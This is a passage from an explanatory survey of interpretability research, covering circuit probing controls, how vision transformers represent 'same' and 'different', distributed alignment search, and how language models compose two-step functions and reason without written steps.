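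*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same criticism of most of the field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running each method on partly trained networks and on networks that cannot contain the mechanism being sought, such as those with random weights.

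Circuit probing holds up fairly well against these criticisms on the arithmetic tasks. A nonlinear map can compute new functions of the neurons, but circuit probing's mask can only remove neurons, so it has far less freedom to construct a variable that the network does not compute. The search also failed for some proposed variables, with empty circuits for *a + b* and *a − b* and a near-chance score for *b²*. It did not find *a²* in the early epochs of the *a² + b* network, which serve as the partly trained comparison that the *Dead Salmons* paper calls for. Lepori and colleagues also trained a linear probe with the objective from step 2. That probe mostly did badly, so the objective alone does not explain their results.

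The controls on GPT-2 address less of the criticism. The sentences with two distractors show that the circuit generalises to new structures, and a similar test exposed the overfitted maps. The removal test would also have caught a feature that the model could do without, like the one in Llama. But the researchers drew the random neurons only from outside the circuit. They also did not repeat the search on an untrained GPT-2, which matters because their earlier work had found that masks could select working subnetworks from random weights.

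None of these controls shows that an explanation is unique. When Méloux and colleagues exhaustively examined a small exclusive-or network, two different algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, each in several places in the network. Circuit probing has no swap test because Lepori and colleagues did not know how several circuits in a block combine into one update, so they could not replace one variable's value without changing the others.

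## How vision models represent "same" and "different"

The variables in the circuit-probing experiments, such as the square of a number, each described a single item. Sameness is a relation between two items, and it can hold for items of any kind. A pair of identical mugs may share no shape, colour or texture with a pair of identical squiggles. A network can learn to recognise a flute by storing patterns typical of flutes, but no such pattern is typical of sameness. A network that had learned the relation itself could judge any pair of objects it can see, including kinds absent from its training data.

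### The trouble with convolutional networks

In 2018 Serre's laboratory reported that convolutional networks, then the standard design for computer vision, had great difficulty judging whether shapes were the same or different. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre trained nine networks on each of 23 visual puzzles made of simple closed curves. Some puzzles depended on layout, such as whether the largest of three shapes lay between the other two. The networks did worse on all the puzzles that depended on whether shapes were identical. In the hardest puzzle, one shape was a mirror image of the other. People had needed about six examples on average to learn that rule, but the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

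The puzzles also looked different from one another, so the team built a second test that used the same images, each containing small square patterns of pixels, for both kinds of question. Networks had to judge whether the patterns were arranged horizontally or vertically, or whether any two of them were identical. They always learned the spatial question quickly. On the same-different question, more than half of the ten training runs stayed at chance accuracy when the image was more than 60 pixels wide, even with 20 million training images. Making the patterns larger did not cause this problem, although larger patterns can take many more forms.

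Ricci and colleagues suggested that the networks had learned "subtraction templates". Each template has a positive region and a negative region, so two identical patterns that fall in these regions cancel out. A template works for any pattern, but only for one relative position. Two patterns four pixels wide can have about 6,400 relative positions in an image 60 pixels wide and about 62,000 in an image 180 pixels wide. The networks would need more templates for larger images, and would never learn a rule that covered every case. The team argued that brains avoid this problem through feedback, including attention and the grouping of features into objects.

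According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, other researchers have cited such studies for the broader claim that networks without feedback connections cannot learn the same-different relation at all. Later work contradicted that claim. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that deeper convolutional networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the basic same-different puzzle, while shallower ones stayed at chance. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes pretrained networks that exceeded 95% accuracy on four same-different puzzles, but needed 400,000 training images.

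Even the networks from 2018 can learn the relation if the training method changes. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained them on ten kinds of shape, first conventionally and then by meta-learning. Conventional training looks for one set of weights with a low error on all the tasks. Their version of meta-learning looks for starting weights *θ* from which a short practice on any one task works well. It minimises

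*sum over tasks of Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))*

where *Lₜ* is the error on task *t* and the expression in brackets is the weights after a small training step of size *α* on that task. Both methods used the same images. Conventional training left the networks at chance on most kinds of shape, while a six-layer network trained by meta-learning was almost perfect. When the researchers left one kind of shape out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95% for seven of the ten kinds and lower for the other three. The 2018 failures therefore depended on the training method as well as on the design.

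### Same and different in unfamiliar images

Brown researchers had meanwhile turned to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Attention lets these models compare any two patches directly, however far apart they are. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared a vision transformer with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They used untrained versions of both models, versions pretrained on labelled photographs, and versions pretrained as part of CLIP, which matches images with captions. They fine-tuned every version on 6,400 images, each with two objects that were either identical pixel by pixel or different. The objects were squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of real objects. The table gives the CLIP transformer's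 accuracy on objects it had not seen, as the median of five training runs. Guessing gives 50%.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Squiggles have no colour or texture, so a model can only compare their shapes. The model that learned from them generalised to all the other objects. Models that learned from objects with colour and texture could compare those instead. After fine-tuning on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer answered "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but had different shapes. After fine-tuning on shapes masked in plain grey, it did so for 2%.

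The CLIP transformers also scored 80% to 90% on rendered scenes of three-dimensional objects on a table, where two copies of one object differ in rotation and lighting. No other combination of design and pretraining did this consistently. However, one of the five runs on squiggles generalised much worse than the rest. The models also learned more slowly than people do. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that infants under a year old need fewer than ten examples.

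### Two stages of processing

Accuracy alone does not show which procedure a model uses, so in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for it inside the models. They used 256 simple objects, made from 16 shapes and 16 colours, and placed each so that it filled exactly one or four patches.

In the identity task, a model sees two objects and must answer "same" only if they match in both shape and colour. In the relational match-to-sample task, the model sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether both pairs show the same relation. Two matching pairs count as "same", and so do two mismatched pairs. Comparing objects across the pairs does not help, because the model must compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results. Children under six and many animals struggle with this task, although many species can solve the identity task.

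The researchers fine-tuned five pretrained transformers and an untrained one on 6,400 images for each task. For each attention head, they then calculated the share of attention that went from each object's patches to anything outside that object. A head with a low share works locally, within objects, and a head with a high share works globally.

In the CLIP model, local heads dominated the first half of the 12 layers and global heads the second half. Attention within objects peaked at layer 3, counting from zero. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the identity task and at layer 5 in match-to-sample, where attention between the pairs peaked later still. This is the order in which a person might solve the task step by step. Lepori and colleagues called the early part the perceptual stage and the later part the relational stage. Other models did not all follow this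 order:

| Pretraining | Images seen (millions) | Identity task | Match-to-sample | Identity, realistic scenes | Two stages in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images and captions) | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | yes |
| DINOv2 (images without labels) | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% | yes, less cleanly |
| ImageNet (labelled photographs) | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% | loosely |
| DINO (images without labels) | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% | no |
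| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% | no |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | no |

The two stages are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. MAE did well on both tasks without them, and DINOv2 performed at chance on the realistic scenes despite showing both stages.

### Swapping a colour with distributed alignment search

Attention patterns show where information moves, but not what the model does with it. Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search to test whether the perceptual stage represents colour and shape separately. This method looks for a variable in a combination of neurons, because a network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables.

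Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method with a tiny network that answers "true" when two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both 1. Its two hidden units are mixtures of the inputs:

*h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q*
*h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q*

The answer is "true" if *h₁ + h₂* is above 1.8. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, the sum is −0.34 + 0.94 = 0.60, so the answer is "false". Suppose a researcher wants to change *p* to 1 in this run, using values from another run in which both inputs are 1. Copying *h₁*, which is 0.60 in the other run, gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer wrongly stays "false". But if the researcher first rotates the pair of units by 20 degrees, the coordinates become *p* and *q*. Copying the first coordinate from the other run and rotating back then gives a sum of 1.88, and the answer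 changes to "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. Lepori and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. They wrote down a candidate algorithm, which extracts the shape and colour of each object, compares the shapes, compares the colours, and answers "same" if both match.
2. They made pairs of images. In one base image, the objects had the same shape, but one was orange and the other brown. The source image contained a brown object. If the orange object received the source's colour, the algorithm's answer would change from "different" to "same".
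3. They ran both images through the frozen model, rotated the objects' vectors at one layer, replaced some coordinates of the base object with those of the source object, rotated back, and let the model finish.
4. They adjusted the rotation and the choice of coordinates until the model's answers agreed with the algorithm's as often as possible, and then tested the result on new pairs.

The source image's answer was also "different", so transferring it could not produce the right result. Other pairs tested the change from "same" to "different".

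In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, the swaps worked for colour and shape in both tasks, and the researchers could change one property without disturbing the other. From layer 5 onwards, the same intervention on CLIP did no better than chance, which fits the idea that the model has already made the comparison by then. This agrees with the probing evidence that CLIP's image encoder keeps each object's properties together.

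The search can mislead by joining unrelated directions, as the parasite features in Pythia and Llama did. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already called this an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the paper's definition of an illusion also covers explanations everyone would accept, and attributed its practical examples to how Makelov et al. had trained and evaluated the method.

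Lepori and colleagues applied the search to the residual stream, as recommended. As a control, they took the colour or shape from the wrong object in the source image, and this did no better than chance. The search did less well on the other pretrained models and on the one trained from scratch, so it does not find separate colour and shape in every model. Geiger and colleagues had found that it could not manipulate small random networks, but increasingly could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

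Because a rotation is linear, the search avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues proved for unrestricted maps, but it can miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. Researchers have found nonlinear encodings in small recurrent networks, though *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a causal variable encoded this way in a pretrained language model.

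### How abstract the comparison is

If the relational stage applies a fully general rule, it should be able to compare any two vectors where the model stores colour, including vectors that stand for no real colour. Lepori and colleagues tested this by writing the same invented vector into both objects of a pair that differed only in colour, to see whether the answer changed to "same". They also wrote different vectors into matching objects. Vectors made by adding the codes of two real objects worked best, then averages of two codes. Vectors sampled from the statistics of real codes had limited success, and random vectors had none. The model's comparison therefore extended beyond memorised objects, but only to vectors fairly similar to those it normally produces.

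Geiger and colleagues had found a more general comparison in a much smaller network. The network solved a task of the same form as match-to-sample, (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*), on random vectors it had never seen. Distributed alignment search matched it perfectly to an algorithm that computes the two equalities first. The network's representation of "*w* equals *x*" could not be split to recover the identity of *w*, so it encoded the relation without the objects. But training on random vectors had required the network to compare arbitrary ones.

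Lepori and colleagues used the match-to-sample task to look for a similar code in the vision models. They trained a probe to predict whether each pair of objects matched, which gave one direction in the residual stream for "same" and another for "different". At layer 5 of the CLIP model, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair reliably made the model treat it as mismatched, whatever objects it contained. Adding the direction for a pair's existing relation had little effect. The intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in DINO, MAE and the ImageNet model. In CLIP's later layers, the probe still predicted the relation almost perfectly, but the intervention mostly failed.

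Separate codes for colour and shape should also help models handle new combinations of the two. The team repeated the fine-tuning with only 32 of the 256 combinations and tested the models on the others. The CLIP model scored 98.5% on the identity task and 98.3% on match-to-sample, while the model trained from scratch scored 76.0% and 50.0%. With completely new shapes and colours, a CLIP model with larger patches still scored 98.0% and 86.2%.

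Models in which the swaps worked better also generalised better, though this correlation covers at most six models. Lepori and colleagues acknowledged that the correlation was not very surprising for new combinations of colour and shape, since some of the images they used to find the colour and shape codes contained combinations missing from the models' training.

These results suggest that some vision transformers, after training on the task, use a staged and partly abstract procedure for two or four simple objects. Lepori and colleagues expected the stages in realistic tasks to be orders of magnitude more complex. The experiments don't show how much of the procedure existed before fine-tuning. Some of its ingredients probably did, because Tartaglini and colleagues had trained simple linear classifiers on the outputs of the unmodified CLIP transformer and reached 80% to 100% accuracy on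 the identity task.

### Failures at either stage

A model could fail because it represents the objects badly or compares them badly. To separate these causes, Lepori and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with extra terms in the training objective. One term pushed the model to store shape in one half of each layer 3 vector and colour in the other. The second rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, then between the objects of a pair, and then, for match-to-sample, between pairs.

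On the identity task, either term alone raised accuracy from 76.5% to about 94%. On match-to-sample, the first term alone brought accuracy to only 54.4%, and the second left it at 50.1%. Together they brought it to 94.1%, and to 77.4% on new combinations of shape and colour. A fix for only one stage may therefore seem useless on a task that needs both. When the researchers dropped parts of the second term, they found that the reward for attention within pairs was essential, while the reward for attention within objects mattered little.

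Pretraining produced both stages without these terms, and Lepori and colleagues suspected that the number of images was responsible. The three models trained on the most images showed two stages, and the two trained on the fewest did not. But the models also had different training objectives, so the cause is uncertain. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues found evidence that the objective matters too. They trained probes to tell whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object, a task on which always answering "no" is right 72.6% of the time. The best probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2, 84.2% on a model trained with labels and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE. Removing this information from a model's activations worsened its performance on later tasks, so the model was using it.

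### Relations in newer models

Chatbots that accept images have had mixed results on comparisons. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) gave vision-language models an image of an object made of several shapes, then a second image in which the whole object had moved. In half of the cases, one part had also shifted relative to the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, leading models at the time, were not significantly better than chance at telling these cases apart in the standard version, where the parts touched. A human tester got every example right. The models improved by 12 to 17 points when the parts were separate or when the object had not moved.

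Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, tested newer models on a form of match-to-sample from developmental psychology. Two sample images share a made-up label and a pattern, such as small, large, small. The model chooses which of two other images should get the same label. One repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other shows the samples' objects in a different pattern. Young children tend to choose the image with the familiar objects and shift towards the pattern as they grow up. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 43%. When the shared relation was the number of objects, the three larger models scored 82.5%, 93.0% and 99.0%.

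Minegishi and colleagues found an order inside open models similar to the one in the Brown study. In two Qwen3.5 models, early layers gave similar vectors to images with the same objects, and later layers gave similar vectors to images with the same pattern. The smallest Qwen3.5 model never made this switch and answered at chance. In the Brown experiments, the early stage supplied the object codes that the later stage compared, but in this task similarity between objects favours a rival answer.

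The team also looked for the attention heads responsible by swapping activations between two runs that showed the candidate images in opposite orders. This method could also pick out a head that only passes on the chosen letter. But removing the three strongest heads reduced how often Gemma-4-26B chose the pattern from 100% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. It also hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles, more than removing three random heads did. When the researchers asked the damaged model to reason step by step in writing, it returned to 100% on the matching task, so it could still reach the relational answer without those heads.

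## How language models compose two functions

The vision models that compared objects worked in stages, with later layers using what earlier layers had extracted. Such a chain is called a composition of functions. If *f* turns a word into its opposite and *g* translates an English word into Spanish, then *g(f(x))* turns "bogus" into "authentic" and then into "auténtico". A language model that answers "auténtico" may have gone through "authentic", or it may have learned to go from "bogus" to "auténtico" in one step. Researchers can look for the intermediate word inside the model.

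### One function at a time

Pavlick's group started with single functions, such as the step from a country to its capital, which Merullo and colleagues traced to the addition of a single vector. They followed such functions through the layers with the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Because every layer adds to the same running vector, a researcher can apply the model's final conversion into word scores early, after any layer *ℓ*:

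*word probabilities after layer ℓ = softmax(E × vector after layer ℓ)*

Here *E* is the matrix the model uses to compute its final word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable word at each layer serves as a running guess at the answer.

Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one solved example (the capital of Somalia) and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model's top guesses were nonsense in the first half of the network, "Poland" at layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The model first retrieved the function's argument and then applied the function to it. The same order appeared on average when models capitalised a colour word or put a verb into the past tense, and it was clearer in larger models.

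The change to "Warsaw" came when a feedforward block added its output vector to the residual stream. To test whether this vector was specific to Poland, the researchers saved it and gave the model a text unrelated to capitals, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the output of the last six feedforward blocks with the saved vector, the model's top word became "Beijing". The vector therefore acted as a "get capital" function that worked for China as well as Poland.

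The vector was a weak version of the function, though. Over all countries, the right capital rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd, and it came first in only 21.3% of cases. The equivalent vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the one for the past tense in 7.8%. In about 37% of the capital-city cases the vector had no real effect, perhaps because the model only loosely associated rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. In GPT-J, a larger model, the procedure worked well only for capitalisation.

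The function matters when a model has to recall something from its training. When the prompt stated that Warsaw was the capital of Poland, GPT-2 reached "Warsaw" without "Poland" as an intermediate step. The researchers also removed feedforward blocks from each network, starting at the top. Removing 24 blocks from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, cut its accuracy by 73 points, to 1%, on questions that required capitalising a colour word from the prompt, and by 17 points on questions that let it copy the word unchanged. In these models, attention can copy an answer from the prompt, but recall depends on the feedforward blocks.

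The mechanism also seems limited to one-to-one relations. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of it when models had to name a country's official language or a person's nationality. Adding a fixed vector *v* always gives different outputs for different inputs, since *x₁ + v = x₂ + v* only if *x₁ = x₂*, so it is poorly suited to mapping many countries to one language. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that arithmetic on meanings works only in the part of a word's vector that encodes meaning. A model's vector for "boat", for example, also encodes the word's first letter and the fact that it is a singular noun.

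### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3 models often failed two-step questions even when they could answer each step separately. They called this the compositionality gap. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether newer models still had the gap and examined what happened inside a model when it answered correctly.

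Khandelwal and Pavlick wrote 18 tasks of the form *g(f(x))*. Some combined two factual lookups, such as finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. Others combined finding a word's opposite with translation, or addition with doubling. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new question, and the examples showed only the input and the final answer. An example might pair "Cape Fear" with 1942 without mentioning its director, Martin Scorsese. The researchers usually left the two functions unnamed to avoid pushing the model towards working in two steps.

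They measured the gap among the examples for which the model could do each step by itself:

*gap = 1 − (both steps and the composition right) / (both steps right)*

If a model can do both steps for 50 films but gives the right year for only 30 of them, the gap is 1 − 30/50, or 40%. The table gives the gap on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

| Model | Type | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | answers at once | 72% |
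| Llama 3, 405 billion | answers at once | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | answers at once | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | answers at once | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | answers at once | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasons in writing first | 31% |
| GPT-4o | answers at once | 49% |
| o4-mini | reasons in writing first | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the version with 70 billion. Written reasoning helped o4-mini more than DeepSeek-R1. The reason for the difference is uncertain because OpenAI has not published how o4-mini works, and the model can use external tools.

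The gap also varied by task, from 20% to 100% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. How often this model could do both steps of a task was not correlated with how often it could combine them (*r²* = 0.00).

Some of the gap probably comes from the prompts. They give only inputs and final answers, so a model has to work out the task as well as do it. When Khandelwal and Pavlick put an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." before the examples, the gap shrank faster as models grew. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters came much closer to closing it, but a clear gap remained.

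### Two routes to a correct answer

To see how Llama 3 3B reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to the question's tokens at every layer. They recorded the reciprocal rank of the input, the intermediate result and the answer, which is 1 for a word ranked first and 0.1 for a word ranked tenth. They used only examples in which the model could do both steps and the composition, which left 12 tasks with enough data.

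On average across these examples, the input peaked first, then the intermediate result, then the answer. This is the pattern for "Poland" and "Warsaw" with one more stage. But the tasks differed sharply. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish word, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. Even adding 10 and doubling produced a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling. Khandelwal and Pavlick call processing "compositional" when the intermediate result is visible and "direct" when it is not.

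Most individual examples were clearly either compositional or direct. The researchers scored each example by the highest reciprocal rank that an intermediate result reached at any layer, and 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Almost every antonym example was compositional and almost every film example was direct, while adding 100 and doubling produced a spread of scores. Scores from four other models also formed two clusters.

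Neither kind of processing reliably produced the right answer. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the intermediate (*r²* = 0.22). Intermediates appeared weaker overall when the model failed, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this to an uneven mix of tasks, because the intermediate was clearly present in many failures within single tasks. For example, a model can represent the right opposite of a word and still give the wrong Spanish translation.

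The researchers suspected that the choice of route depends on whether training has already given the model a shortcut. If one fixed vector leads from each film to the right year, the model has less need to find the director. To test this, they looked for a vector *v* for each task such that

*input vector of x + v ≈ output vector of g(f(x))*

A word's input vector represents it as it enters the network, and the model scores the word by comparing its final state with the word's output vector. The researchers fitted *v* on 100 examples and measured how closely it pointed to the right answers on the others. The better the fit, the weaker the intermediate result, with an *r²* of 0.65. The average *r²* over Llama 3 3B and the four other models was 0.66.

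This extends the finding about capitals from one function to a pair. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats whatever it represents well after training as a primitive, a unit it can use whole, and composes primitives to handle the rest. On this view, "film to director's year of birth" can be a primitive even though a person would treat it as two facts. The evidence is a correlation over 12 tasks, three of which differ only in the language of the translation. The fit for the second step alone also predicted the route fairly well (*r²* = 0.51), while the fit for the first step did not (0.02). The experiment did not test whether changing the geometry changes the route.

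A study from the same year found the compositional pattern much more consistently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, gave four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 15 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and capitalising it. Besides using the logit lens, they stopped the model from attending to the examples in its prompt from a chosen layer onwards. When they did this from an early layer, the model often gave an intermediate result, such as "slow" for "fast". When they did it from a later layer, the model gave the full answer, "Slow". The model apparently picked up the two rules at different layers.

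Yang, Li and colleagues also took the average activation from prompts for a two-step task and inserted it into example-free prompts for one of the steps. On average, this produced 66% of the improvement that examples would have brought, so the activation contained something close to a separate instruction for each step. The share varied widely. For example, when the task was to find a word's opposite and capitalise it, the share was 92% for finding the opposite but 24% for capitalising.

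The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. All 15 tasks combine different kinds of operation, such as recalling a fact and then changing its format or language, and Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast helped them separate the steps. None of the tasks chains two facts about the world, as the film task does. Both studies found the intermediate word on the task they share, which is giving the Spanish for a word's opposite.

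### Intermediates that the logit lens can miss

The director may be present in a form that the logit lens cannot read. The lens finds information only if it lies along the directions the model uses to choose its next word. An intermediate result need not lie along them, because the model isn't about to output it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, showed that the logit lens can miss information that a vector contains. They used a different decoder, Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another run whose prompt is designed to make the model describe it. Their prompt listed "Syria", "Leonardo DiCaprio" and "Samsung", each with a short description, and ended with a placeholder that they overwrote with the vector. Given a vector from an early layer, the model often described the right person even when the logit lens did not rank that person's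 name among the top words.

Khandelwal and Pavlick replied by repeating their analysis with another version of Patchscopes, whose prompt repeats random words in pairs so that the model tends to repeat whatever the copied vector encodes. The tasks that had shown intermediate results mostly still did, but the relationship with geometry weakened to an *r²* of 0.30. They also thought that the logit lens might be better aligned with the information they were looking for.

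The researchers also replied with an intervention, using pairs of tasks that share a first step, such as opposite-then-Spanish and opposite-then-German. For example, one run might turn "bogus" into "auténtico", while another turns "philosophical" into "practical" and then into "praktisch". They copied an activation from the German run into the Spanish run, choosing a place where the intermediate word was clearly readable. If the activation contains "practical" and the model uses it, the Spanish run should move towards "práctico", which neither run would otherwise have produced.

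On average, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95 and the score for the Spanish translation of the other run's opposite rose by 0.20. The score for the German answer rose by 0.24, so the activation also contained either that answer or the instruction to translate into German. These changes are good evidence that the intermediate has an effect in the antonym tasks, though copying the activation lowered the original answer's score more than it raised the predicted answer's. Effects were smaller for tasks about companies and their products. In the arithmetic tasks, the intervention mainly raised the score for the other run's final answer, so the activation may have contained that answer.

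The copied activations had larger effects on examples with a visible intermediate than on those without one, which supports the distinction between the two routes. A hidden intermediate is still possible, because a model that represents the director in another format would also be unaffected by an activation in the usual one. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that their methods decode only some of what a model represents. For the film task, they have shown that the director does not appear in the form that other intermediates take. Researchers could use circuit probing, which does not depend on the model's vocabulary, to look for the director in other forms, but failing to find it would not prove that it is absent.

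### When the first step finishes too late

Finding a readable intermediate result in a model does not explain why models so often fail to use it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues studied each step separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), testing three LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They call the unnamed middle term, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity.

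The researchers tested the first step, identifying the singer, by checking whether naming "Superstition" instead of another song made "Stevie" more probable under the logit lens at the end of the song's title. It did in about 70% of cases. They tested the second step by artificially strengthening this signal and checking whether the model's completion moved closer to the one it gave for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% if each were a coin toss. For up to 23% of the types of question, however, they occurred together in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were better at the first step but hardly any better at the second.

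Biran and colleagues proposed that language models can fail at two-step questions because the second step starts too late in the network. They studied six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, and removed questions that a model could answer with part of the chain missing. When a model correctly completed "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", John Lennon typically became readable at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, and Yoko Ono became readable only later, at the last word of the prompt. In LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters, the two steps' answers became readable at about layers 8 and 17 on average. A transformer stores different information at different depths and its vectors pass through each layer once, so the layers that remain after the first step may not contain the fact that the second step needs.

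If so, a second pass through the early layers should help. In a method they call back-patching, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, put it back at an earlier layer in the same position, and let the model continue. When a model could answer both steps separately but failed the combined question, some combination of layers produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases. This is an upper limit on what the method could achieve, because the researchers tried every combination and counted any success. How to choose the right layers in advance remains unsolved.

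The order in which a language model processes information can also cause errors outside questions about facts. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) studies errors such as a model reading that a man walked to the bank to go fishing, then saying he can use a cash machine there. The paper compares the cause to a race condition, a fault in which a program runs two processes at once but relies on one finishing before the other. The model has to use the fishing context to interpret "bank" before it uses that interpretation to process the question. If it processes the question too soon, later corrections to its interpretation of "bank" don't affect the answer.

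The researchers mainly tested Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a clue and a yes-or-no question, and the model received credit only if it also answered the opposite question correctly, so guessing gives 25%. Adding up to five unrelated sentences to the prompt sharply reduced accuracy. Blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised it, but both interventions worked only in the first half of the network. This is consistent with the logit lens results, in which the model's eventual answer became readable at about layer 20.

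Replacing the vector for "bank" with one from a prompt without the extra sentences raised accuracy. So did moving a later vector for "bank" back to an earlier layer. Moving the vector could have helped simply because it got more processing, so the researchers repeated the test while holding the moved vector fixed through the layers in between, and the gains were similar. Random changes to the vectors helped far less, even though they also had many chances to succeed. These controls are strong evidence that the order of the steps matters. The method still requires someone to know which word to move. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun suggested building models with recurrent connections, so that results from later layers could reach earlier ones.

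Later research on two-step questions is consistent with this. According to the summary in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

### Reasoning without written steps in 2026

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Models can avoid much of the difficulty by writing out the steps, because the intermediate answer then becomes part of the text that the early layers process. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes how models can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" by reasoning step by step, but often fail when they must answer immediately. Recent measurements show that the best models have become much better at answering immediately.

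At the start of 2026, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested whether models could answer chained questions without writing out their reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT). One example is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" The questions join unrelated facts, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the whole chain. Always giving the most common answer scores below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

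The figures for Claude and Gemini come from tests with filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The filler contains no useful information but gives the model more token positions to compute on. It raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning and counted any response that contained it as wrong, but there is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it.

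These scores measure accuracy, not the compositionality gap, since a wrong answer may also come from a missing fact. If Gemini had both facts available whenever it got the two-step answer right, its gap on these questions was at most 40%, and smaller if some of its wrong answers came from missing facts. This limit is not comparable with the gaps of 39% and 49% in Khandelwal and Pavlick's study, because the questions differ.

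Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) took a broader measure in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning, and estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that each model gets right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. This figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days.

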